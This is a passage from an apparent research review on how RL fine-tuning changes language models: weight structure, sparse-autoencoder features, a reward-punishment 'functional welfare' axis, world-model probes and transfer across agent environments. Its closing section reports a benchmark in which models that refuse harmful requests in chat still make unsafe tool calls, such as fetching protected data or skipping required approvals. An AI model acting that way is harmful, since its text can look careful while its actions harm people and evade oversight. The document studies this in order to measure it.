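$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where the vector $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, $u_i$ is the output that this pattern produces, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection. The parts with the largest strengths are the matrix's principal directions. RL hardly altered these strengths and rotated the principal directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. RL's changes also fell on the weights that contribute most to the principal directions less often than chance would predict.

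The proposed explanation begins with the fact that RL trains on the model's own output, so each update moves the policy only a short way. Under certain assumptions, a small change in the policy implies a small change $\Delta W$ in each weight matrix. A standard theorem then limits how far the $k$ strongest directions can turn,

$$\sin\theta\le\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}},$$

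where $\theta$ is the largest angle between the old and new directions. If there is a wide gap between the strengths of the strong and weak directions, a small change cannot turn the strong ones far. This limit applies to one update, however, and thousands of small rotations could add up to a large one. The evidence that they do not comes from the measurements of finished models.

An experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base supports the idea that the pretrained weights determine where RL changes the model. The researchers rearranged the weights in two layers without changing what the model computed. After RL, the positions of the changes in those layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at chance level, while the overlap in other layers stayed high. Some overlap was bound to be lost, because the rearrangement moved the weights that RL would otherwise have changed. Still, the result shows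 that the network's design alone does not determine the positions.

A more informative test restricted which weights RL could train. Training only the weights with little influence on the principal directions, plus the smallest weights, came close to ordinary RL with about 70% of the weights trained. Training only the half of the weights with the most influence on those directions did worst of all the restrictions tested. A variant of LoRA that starts from the principal directions also brought no clear gain over ordinary LoRA, and its training often collapsed earlier at high learning rates.

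Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in six models trained as agents, including GiGPO models trained on WebShop and ALFWorld. Feng and colleagues had seen very large gains from GiGPO in both environments, so performance can improve greatly while the main structure of the weights changes little. The model's internal vectors may still change substantially. Takagi's fine-tuned GPT-2 had much the same weights as before but very different vectors, so researchers need to examine the vectors separately.

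### Features that changed during mathematics training

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed the features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, trains one SAE per layer on vectors pooled from the starting model and all the later saved versions, then keeps that SAE fixed so that features can be compared across versions. SAEs trained separately on each version would number their features arbitrarily, and feature 500 in one would be unrelated to feature 500 in the next.

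The SAE turns a vector $x$, after rescaling, into a list of feature activities $z$ and back again:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function TopK keeps the 32 most active of 12,288 features and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The drift of feature $f$ is the change in its average activity between the start and end of training,

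$$\Delta_f=\bar a_f(T)-\bar a_f(0).$$

A positive drift means that RL made the feature more active.

Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6, 0.017 in layer 20 and 0.060 in layer 27, close to the output of the 28-layer network. Features that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. Those that became less active responded to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting phrases. About 86% of the total increase occurred in the first 50 steps.

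These findings make sense given the reward, which gave the model a point only if its answer was correct and appeared inside a special marker that the researchers call a wrapper. They therefore measured strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer inside the wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which ignores the wrapper. In one of their examples, the starting model works out the right answer, 7, but omits the wrapper. The trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds the wrapper.

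To find out whether the features caused the improvement, the researchers added the directions that RL had strengthened to layer 27 of the starting model,

$$x'=x+\alpha\sum_{f\in S}W_{\text{dec}}[:,f],$$

where $S$ is the set of strengthened features and $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering. The best strength was 10. At 20, the model's output broke down and strict accuracy fell to zero.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Replies with a wrapper |
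|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

The steered model matched the trained one without any change to its weights. The published margins of error imply a test of about 120 problems, so the strict scores correspond to 6 correct answers for the original model, 23 for the steered model and 21 for the trained one. The steered model's lead is too small to be meaningful, and so is the difference between the share of the gain recovered in these figures and the roughly 80% reported in the paper's summary. The improvement in strict accuracy is large enough to be convincing, but the rise in lenient accuracy after RL amounts to about four problems and could be chance.

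In at least one run, RL changed more than format. Du and colleagues also identified a set of features tied to arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of format features changed it by less than 0.01. But activating the arithmetic features in the starting model recovered only 0.06 of the roughly 0.34 gained through RL. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the starting model. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations apparently cannot replace a calculation that has to continue over many tokens.

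The SAE left about half of the variation in the vectors unexplained, so it may have missed some changes. The vectors were also taken at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. The larger limitation for understanding agents is that this small model answered mathematics problems in one reply, with no environment to act in. Format matters in environments too, but rewarding a model in ALFWorld for format alone raised its success rate by only about 2 percentage points, so better formatting cannot explain most of RL's gains there.

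### A maze of neutral emoji

An environment also contains words and situations that already have good or bad associations. If RL on a household game changes how a model represents success, part of the change may come from what the model had read about clean kitchens and broken plates. *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) tried to remove such associations by training language models in a maze made of office-supply emoji. The model chooses one of four directions at each step. In the basic version, reaching a ruler is rewarded, reaching a card index is punished, and receipts mark the ordinary path. Africa's replication, *functional-wellbeing*, uses the original maze and gives the values as +20, −10 and −0.1 per step.

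Once the models had learned the maze, the researchers averaged their internal vectors for moves that ended on each kind of tile. Writing these averages as $\bar a_G$ for the rewarded tile, $\bar a_M$ for the punished one and $\bar a_P$ for the path, the reward and punishment vectors are

$$v_G=\bar a_G-\frac{\bar a_M+\bar a_P}{2},\qquad v_M=\bar a_M-\frac{\bar a_G+\bar a_P}{2}.$$

The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.85 (1 means identical directions and −1 means opposite ones). Some of this opposition comes from the formula, because the rewarded and punished averages each count positively in one vector and negatively in the other. Three averages at equal distances from each other would give −0.5. A stricter formula subtracts only the path average from each of the other two, so three equally distant averages would give +0.5. The vectors were still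 opposed under this formula, so the models seem to represent reward and punishment as two ends of one scale.

The researchers then used the vectors on tasks unrelated to mazes. Adding the punishment vector made a model describe its own state more negatively, express more uncertainty and refuse more requests. It also made the model backtrack excessively in its reasoning. The vector raised the probability of words for failure and impossibility, and it lined up with the model's representations of negative emotions. The reward vector had the opposite effects. On mathematics and general knowledge questions, the model's internal vectors were closer to the reward vector when its answer was right and closer to the punishment vector when it was wrong, even among answers given with similar confidence.

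The emoji themselves could have caused these effects if, for example, models associate card indexes with tedious work. The researchers therefore swapped the rewarded and punished emoji and trained again, and the effects followed the reward rather than the emoji. The effects also held across model families and sizes, different RL algorithms, and both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Vectors taken from a model trained on the maze had the same effects on sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal when the researchers added them to a model that had not been trained on it. The effects also appeared in models that had only been pretrained. The untrained model did not connect the direction with particular emoji, and vectors computed from its own behaviour in the maze showed little of the same structure. Han and colleagues conclude that RL had linked the maze's outcomes to an existing scale instead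 of creating a new one.

They call this scale functional welfare, meaning the model's estimate of how well or badly things are going relative to its goals. They define it by its effects on behaviour and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

According to the conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, most of the effects remained when SFT replaced RL, which limits what the experiment can show about RL in particular. Learning from examples which tile to aim for may be enough for a model to associate that tile with success. The steering tests also don't establish that a trained model uses this scale when it chooses a move in the maze.

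In Africa's replication, the cosine in Qwen3-14B fell from +0.15 early in training to −0.86 later. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B that failed to master the maze, it was +0.09. This fits the idea that the opposition develops as a model learns the task, though one failed run is weak evidence. The cosine in Qwen3-4B was −0.54, only slightly below the −0.5 that the original formula would give for three equally distant averages.

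### Whether trained models represent the state of the world

An agent that plans needs some internal record of the current situation and of what its actions will do, which researchers call a world model. They can look for one with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact, such as whose turn it is, from the model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it.

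In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) probed chat models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters before and after GRPO on tic-tac-toe. The models received a board position and had to name a legal move or the best one, so each episode lasted a single move. After RL, they chose the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and set-up. Without RL, models forced to use the same answer format did so in at most 8%.

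The probes' scores barely changed despite this improvement. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random example of a fact above a random non-example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probes for whose turn it was and for how far the game had progressed scored 1 before and after RL. The probe for the strategic situation, such as having to block a threat, stayed at 0.86. The probe for recognising boards that are rotations or reflections of each other went from 0.69 to 0.68.

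Nagar and Tan did find a change in which facts dominated the vectors. In the middle of the network, the stage of the game became more prominent and whose turn it was became less so. They located the choice of move in much later layers. For 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves, they ran the model on one board while copying in the vector from the other. When they did this in layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying and 12 when the copied vector came from an unrelated board. Copying in layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

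The researchers conclude that RL taught the models to rely more on facts stated in the prompt, without developing ideas such as symmetry. The models' behaviour supports the conclusion about symmetry, since they chose matching moves on rotated or reflected boards only 57% of the time. When the board appeared as a grid of characters instead of a description in words, the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44%. But greater reliance on the prompt does not fully explain how a model finds the best move several times as often as it did before RL. Much of the strategic situation could already be read from inside the model, and RL may have taught the later layers to act on it. The researchers also took their readings before the model wrote its reasoning, so they could not see ideas it developed while reasoning.

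*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) used probes on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained only with SFT. The model learned to write complete plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages by air. Some versions were trained on efficient plans and others on random sequences of valid moves. When they only had to write the actions, nearly all versions solved almost every new problem of the sizes seen in training.

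Probes could distinguish valid next actions from invalid ones almost perfectly, but they were less successful at decoding the state. They could detect whether the robot arm was empty, but not reliably which block was on which. These planners had therefore learned only a partial world model, at least in a form that a simple probe can decode.

Emami and colleagues got a different result when they examined the models' probabilities. They listed all the possible next actions partway through a plan and checked whether the model gave every valid action a higher probability than any invalid one. Models trained on random sequences without intermediate states did so in about 81% of cases, while models trained on efficient plans did so in only 4% to 9%. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that those models can't distinguish valid actions from invalid ones, because learning to take the best action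 doesn't require ranking valid but pointless actions above impossible ones. The models trained on efficient plans also did better on larger problems. With six blocks instead of the three to five in training, they reached the goal 59% of the time, while the models trained on those random sequences never did.

Both studies found information inside the model that its actions did not reflect. For example, Nagar and Tan's probes perfectly distinguished boards that cannot occur in a real game, but the models kept playing normally on them. The tic-tac-toe experiment also shows why an agent's probe results need to be compared with the starting model's. The probe score was perfect both before and after training, so the later score alone would have looked like something the model had learned from RL.

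For agents that act over many steps, direct tests of prediction may be more useful than probes. RWML rewarded models for predicting the next observation, which improved their actions even before any RL on tasks. The starting models evidently lacked knowledge of what actions do or had trouble using it, and RL could improve this when it rewarded accurate predictions.

### Selecting old abilities or adding new ones

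Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a language model new abilities or makes it use its existing abilities more reliably. Du and colleagues summarise the two sides. Some studies found that RL only concentrates probability on solutions the starting model could already produce, and that even rewards unrelated to correctness can raise accuracy. Others found that RL encourages correct reasoning and that long training extends the range of problems a model can solve.

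The usual test is to sample many answers from the starting model. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a Qwen2.5 mathematics model got wrong with its most probable answer before RL and got right afterward, and sampled 64 answers to each from the starting model.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

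The starting model could already get all 29 right some of the time. Its average success rate on them was 23.5% per attempt, so RL made it reliably get right what it already got right fairly often. The test checks only the final number, so a sampled answer can be right by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a rate that high.

Results from prompting with worked examples support the same view for easy problems. In another comparison by Du and colleagues, a few examples raised the starting model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached through RL. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. On these harder problems, RL either added something new or brought out an ability that a few examples could not.

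Longer training also improved more than format. One run plateaued early because its learning rate had shrunk almost to zero. When the researchers continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model. They describe this as a modest gain in real reasoning. This gain is consistent with the weight comparisons, in which the two models with the longest RL training from a shared starting point had the fewest unchanged weights. However, more change in the weights does not necessarily mean new ability.

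The disagreement depends partly on what counts as an existing ability. A language model gives every text some probability, however small, so strictly speaking, RL never makes an impossible answer possible. In practice, researchers call an ability new if the starting model does not show it within some number of attempts. In 64 attempts, a model will usually find a solution that it produces 5% of the time per attempt and usually miss one that it produces 0.1% of the time.

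This matters much more for agents than for mathematics problems. Suppose a task requires 20 correct moves in a row and the starting model has a 60% chance of making each one. It will complete the task about once in 27,000 attempts, so in a test with 64 attempts it would almost certainly fail every time and be counted as unable to do the task. If RL raises the probability of each move to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. This is a new ability when measured over whole episodes, but it comes from the model becoming more reliable at individual moves it already preferred.

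Feng and colleagues' smaller model may be a real case of this. During RL, it learned to complete two-object tasks in ALFWorld that it had never completed before, probably by combining skills from one-object tasks. Learning to combine these skills reliably is useful, even if no single move was new.

A test for agents should therefore sample the starting model at individual decisions as well as over whole episodes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues came close to this when they compared a model's sampled actions in identical situations before and after RL, but they measured which version acted better. A test of selection would measure how often the starting model's samples already included the action that the trained version preferred.

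## Whether skill learned in one environment carries to others

RL fine-tuning can make a model succeed far more often in the environment where it trained, but how much of that skill carries over depends partly on what changes. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) distinguishes an environment (the states, the actions and the rules that connect them) from a task (the reward, the starting state and the time limit). Moving the key to another corner of the room creates a new task in the same environment. An online shop is a new environment, because the agent sees different things and gives different commands. A mathematics problem differs even more, because the model writes a single reply and never has to act on an observation.

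### From easy tasks to hard ones

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied transfer within and between five environments. WebShop, TextCraft, ALFWorld and BabyAI appeared in earlier sections. In the fifth, SearchQA, the model answers questions using a search engine. They used GRPO to train the 3- and 7-billion-parameter instruct versions of Qwen2.5.

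The researchers divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. Training on only WebShop's easy tasks raised the model's score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% it reached by training on hard tasks. Much of what it had to learn was evidently how the shop works, which is the same for every purchase. Transfer was weaker in SearchQA, where each question requires different facts. Training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4% to 21.1%, compared with 27% after training on hard ones.

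Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. This order beat training on all tasks together in seven of ten comparisons, but only by one to three points, and it lost by similar margins in the other three.

### How to build and read a transfer table

To measure transfer between environments, researchers train a separate copy of the model in each of $K$ environments and test every copy in all of them. Let $S_{ij}$ be the score in environment $j$ after training in environment $i$, and $S_{0j}$ the score before training. The gain in the training environment and the average change elsewhere are

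$$\Delta^{\text{in}}_i=S_{ii}-S_{0i},\qquad \Delta^{\text{out}}_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(S_{ij}-S_{0j}\right).$$

The table gives the 7B model's scores in percent. WebShop and BabyAI award partial credit.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
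| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

A row shows how the model scored in every environment after training in one of them, and a column shows how it scored in one test environment after each kind of training. The environments differ in difficulty, so scores have to be compared with the top row, which shows the model before training. For example, the model scored 79.2% in BabyAI after training in WebShop, but it had already scored 67% there without any training.

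The bold scores are 15 to 65 points above the top row, while the average change elsewhere is 3.4 points. The pattern was the same for the 3B model. Training it in WebShop raised its WebShop score from 15.3% to 87.9% and its scores in other environments by 6.3 points on average.

BabyAI accounts for more than 60% of the 7B model's total gain in held-out environments. Without it, the average gain falls from 3.4 points to 1.7. Xi and colleagues attribute the easy gains in BabyAI and TextCraft to how little background knowledge these environments require. In ALFWorld, training in other environments lowered the score slightly on average. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, which gives an agent new to the environment little help in correcting itself.

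The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the score rose from 28.6% to 47.1%. In one example, the untrained model pasted the customer's whole request into the shop's search box and got mostly irrelevant products. The model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item. Both environments require searching well, although SearchQA is about trivia and WebShop is about shopping.

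The worst result came from training in BabyAI and testing in WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model struggled because it had come to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI gives at every step. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because none of the other environments provides a list, yet the same model improved in TextCraft and ALFWorld. The 3B model trained in BabyAI also improved in WebShop, from 15.3% to 28.4%, but got worse in ALFWorld.

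### Training in one environment after another

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The model kept most of its skill in the first environment, where its score fell by an average of 2 points. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9% to 71.6% after further training in SearchQA.

The first round of training rarely helped the model score higher in the second environment. In 15 of the 20 pairs, it scored lower there than a model trained only in that environment, and the average over all 20 pairs was 2.3 points lower. Scores sometimes fell more in environments the model had not trained in. After training in ALFWorld, the model scored 72.9% in BabyAI, but training next in WebShop cut this to 49.7%, below the untrained model's 67%. The order of training also affected scores. The model scored 40.6% in TextCraft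 after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25% after training in the reverse order.

Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a mixture of them, though the model forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA over the long sequence. Mixed training is therefore a practical way to get one model that does well in several known environments. The mixed-training results don't measure how well that model would do in a new environment, because all five were in the mixture.

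### When scores elsewhere fall

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got less encouraging results with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, the puzzle Sokoban and the school-science game ScienceWorld. Without further training, the model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so it had little skill there to lose. The team therefore prepared two starting models, one with 20 steps of RL in WebShop and another that also had a supervised warm-up on expert play in ScienceWorld and on the model's own episodes from WebShop and ALFWorld.

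They then trained each starting model in one environment for 150 steps and tested it in the others, repeating every experiment three times. Of 18 scores in held-out environments, 16 fell. The table shows the warm-up model's results, with changes in percentage points.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Average episode length | Gain there | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
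| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model keeps more of its other skills when it trains in an environment with information-rich states and tasks that need a lot of planning. They measure information by the length of the state description and planning by the length of an episode, counting each failed episode as 50 steps, the maximum. Realism mattered less. ALFWorld's household chores resemble ScienceWorld's laboratory work much more than Sokoban's box-pushing puzzles do, yet training in ALFWorld reduced the ScienceWorld score from 18% to 10%, while training in Sokoban reduced it only to 13%.

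With just four environments, this pattern could easily be coincidence, and Liu and colleagues call it indicative rather than conclusive. Their planning measure is also hard to separate from how often the model initially fails, because each failure counts as 50 steps. Another explanation is that a model forgets more when it learns more, since ALFWorld had both the largest gain and the largest loss. To test this, the researchers trained longer in Sokoban, until the gain reached 68.4 points. The average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points but remained below ALFWorld's 6.7, so the amount learned explains only part of the difference.

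### Distractors, written reasoning and warm-up

A stronger test changes how much information an environment contains but not its tasks. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training episodes. In ALFWorld, for example, the added text might describe a blue wall or a monitor showing a random shopping page. The correct actions and the rewards stayed the same, so the model had to learn which parts of an observation to ignore. The researchers suggest adding more text until performance in the training environment drops noticeably.

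Distractors raised 11 of the 15 held-out scores, and the average gain across all 15 was 2.8 points. The effect was largest for some of the worst losses. After training in Sokoban, the model that had no warm-up fell from 34.4% to 15% on WebShop without distractors, and to 24.8% with them. Only one of the 15 scores ended above its level before training, so distractors mostly reduce the losses that training causes. The results support the claim that richer observations help, although the variety of the added text may matter more than its length.

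Written reasoning mattered even more for some pairs of environments. After training in ALFWorld, the warmed-up model scored 30.5% in WebShop if it reasoned before each action, but 1% if it had to act immediately. This would have been hard to predict from performance in ALFWorld, where the model without the warm-up did slightly better without reasoning (77% against 73%). Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can learn an environment's patterns as reflexes that fail elsewhere. But they switched reasoning off in both training and testing, so some of the drop may come from testing the model in an unfamiliar environment without reasoning.

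The supervised warm-up reduced score losses in the environments it covered but increased them in others. Training in Sokoban lowered the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15% without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34% with it. Training in WebShop raised the score in Sokoban, which the warm-up did not cover, from 12.5% to 12.8% without the warm-up, but lowered it from 14.1% to 9% with it. Developers who don't know which environments a model will work in therefore have reason to make the warm-up data as broad as possible.

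### Why the two studies disagree

Xi and colleagues found small average gains in held-out environments, while Liu and colleagues found losses in almost every case. The choice of environments cannot fully explain this difference, because both studies tested transfer between WebShop and ALFWorld. After training in ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues' models scored about 6 points higher on WebShop, while Liu and colleagues' models scored 8 to 19 points lower.

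The starting models probably account for much of the difference. Xi and colleagues began with ordinary instruct models that had not been trained in the test environments. Liu and colleagues' models had recently been trained in most of theirs, so their held-out scores partly measure how well a model keeps a new skill through further training. Models in Xi and colleagues' sequential experiments kept such skills well, but they had trained in the first environment until they stopped improving. A skill learned in twenty steps of RL in WebShop may be more fragile.

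The model family may also matter. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruct version of Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tests. On BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection of automatically checked problems, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell.

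Cheng and colleagues explain such results with a simplified model of reasoning, in which a language model first picks a strategy $z$ for a problem and then carries it out. With a single training problem $x$, the probability of using that strategy on a new problem $x'$ becomes

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(z\mid x')\propto\pi_{\text{before}}(z\mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(z\mid x)}\right]^{c},$$

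where $c$ measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose a model uses each of two strategies half the time, and RL raises the one that works on the training problem to 90%. On a new problem with $c=0.5$, the favoured strategy rises to 75% and the other falls to 25%. If the new problem needs the favoured strategy, training has helped, and if it needs the other one, training has halved the chance of success.

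The formula rests on strong simplifying assumptions, and the experiments test single replies, not agents. It still shows why similarity alone does not guarantee good transfer, and why the same training can help one model and hurt another. For example, SearchQA and WebShop both reward short, specific searches, but a habit of choosing from a list would hurt performance in a shop that has no list. This would affect only models that had picked up the habit.

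### From games to mathematics

If a game teaches general reasoning, training on it should also help outside games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Each model played both sides, so its opponent improved along with it. The researchers averaged its scores on eight tests, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they used SFT on 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

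| Model | Before | After SFT on games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The two base models gained about 10 points, while the chat model and the model that had already learned to reason gained 2 points or less. A base model has the most to gain from learning to work through a problem and give a readable answer. The researchers' tests on games are consistent with this. In the dice game Pig, which was not part of the training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of its matches against a Gemini model. After training on any one of the three games, it won about 98%, but an instruct model with no game training did equally well. Over six games, self-play raised the base model's average from 18.7% to 59.5%, compared with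 57.6% for the instruct model without game training.

Better formatting probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in reasoning, because the choice of opponent also mattered. A model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent learned to win 62.5% of its games but improved less at reasoning than one trained by self-play, although both wrote their moves in the same way. Training against random moves did not improve reasoning, but that run collapsed, so it is weak evidence about formatting.

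In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on a much wider mixture of 100 game tasks drawn as grids of characters. They trained other copies on 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. Before this training, the model was right in 56% of attempts at 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems, compared with 59% after training on code, 62.3% after mathematics and 63.5% after games. They tested all the models on the same problems and counted unreadable answers as wrong.

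Much of this improvement may come from finishing within the token limit. Before training, 22.6% of the model's answers hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens, and after training on games only 6.5% did. If half of the answers that no longer hit the limit were correct, that would add 8 points, slightly more than the whole gain. Finishing sooner is useful, but it is different from learning to solve new kinds of problem. The advantage over mathematics training also depended on the token limit and the number of attempts. With limits of about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, the model trained on mathematics did better, and with three attempts per problem at the longest limit, the two models solved about equally many. On competition mathematics, training on games made almost no difference (78.6% before and 78.4% after).

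Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, used a measure less sensitive to formatting. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was right, since a model whose only fault is bad formatting will usually have at least one answer marked right. They took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that was already instruction-tuned and trained it further only on logic puzzles. Of 100 very hard mathematics problems, it solved 16 before this training, 23 after SFT on a stronger model's puzzle solutions and 29 after RL.

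This is better evidence that puzzles can help with mathematics, though part of the gain came from imitating a stronger reasoner, and RL added only six solved problems over SFT. RL made the model's chains of calculation and checking longer, but the model proposed tentative ideas 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often. When the researchers added a reward for correct solutions to which the SFT model assigned low probability, the model kept more of both behaviors and solved 36 problems. *Stratagem* (2026) addresses a similar concern, that rewarding only the result of a game cannot distinguish general reasoning from tricks that work in that game. It adds a reward for reasoning that appears abstract enough to transfer, and reports its largest gains in competition mathematics.

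### Ordinary questions and instructions

Two of the tests in *SPIRAL* are close to ordinary question answering. After self-play, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score rose from 30.2% to 32.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 49.1% to 50.4% on questions from many academic subjects. The DeepSeek model improved by similar amounts. These gains are too small to show that games made the models more knowledgeable, but the models showed no sign of forgetting what they knew.

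SFT on games did more damage than RL, lowering the DeepSeek model's score on the science questions from 48.6% to 44.5%. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar difference in mathematics, where SFT on another model's solutions made Gemma worse at everything they tested outside mathematics. In their simplified model, SFT favours only the strategy in the demonstration, whereas RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problem and so preserves more of the model's earlier preferences. RL may also cause less forgetting because it changes the weights less. It still causes some, including in Gemma.

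The evidence on whether skill learned in games carries over to programming is inconclusive. After Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a model on games, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, while its score on a harder set rose from 8% to 8.9%, but both changes could be due to chance.

None of these agent-training studies included a standard test of instruction following, such as one that checks whether a model keeps to a requested length or format. WebShop comes closest, because the agent has to find a product that meets a customer's requirements. The 7B model's fall to 10.3% after training in BabyAI shows that narrow agent training can make a model much worse at carrying out a request in an unfamiliar setting, but not whether the same model would also follow instructions less well in conversation.

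### From a few environments to thousands

The agents in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and most trained in a single environment or on a few games. A model that trains in thousands of environments may transfer its skills much better. Training in one environment rewards any habit that suits its particular commands and observations. If only a few environments in a large mixture listed the valid actions, an agent that depended on the list would fail in most episodes, and RL would discourage that habit. Adding distractors, which introduced a little artificial variety, already reduced the losses, and this fits the argument.

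Model size could also affect how well skills transfer. In the 2021 instruction-tuning experiments from the first section, tuning made models of 8 billion parameters and below worse at unseen kinds of task but improved a much larger one. If RL on agent tasks has a similar effect, judging large models by the losses in small ones would overestimate the risk. This is only an analogy, because those experiments used SFT and tasks that required a single response.

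The direct test would be to train the same model in 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments for the same number of episodes, then test each version in the same set of new environments. *GlyphBench* has 100 tasks but does not provide this comparison, because it measured transfer only from the full set of games. Commercial models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen rapidly, which fits the idea that broad training transfers well, but those models may also have been trained on similar games.

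## Whether behaviour learned in chat governs actions, and the reverse

Chat training teaches a model how to behave as well as how to answer, and in particular to refuse harmful requests. Developers have mostly judged that behaviour by what the model writes. But a model with tools can also send a payment or open a private file, and its text may still read like a careful assistant's reply. Agent training raises the reverse question of whether learning to act changes how a model behaves in chat, because a model that practises completing tasks gets little practice at declining them.

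### The same request with and without tools

To test whether refusals in chat carry over to actions, researchers can give a model the same request in plain chat and again with tools, then compare what it said in chat with what it did when it had tools. A tool is a function, such as one that looks up a patient's record, that the harness describes in the prompt and runs when the model calls it.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts for such a test, half of them harmful, covering finance, health care, education and law. Each request has a chat version, an ordinary version with five tools, and a version that puts more pressure on the model, also with tools. A fixed set of 20 rules determines whether a tool call is unsafe, for example because it requests protected data or lacks a required approval. The rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless requests,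 so false alarms have little effect on the results.

The main measure leaves out requests that the model would have helped with anyway:

$$D=\frac{\text{harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{harmful requests refused in chat}}.$$

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools available, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289, so $D$ is 52%. The third column of the table gives $D$ for all five models. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often each model made an unsafe call when it had not refused in chat.

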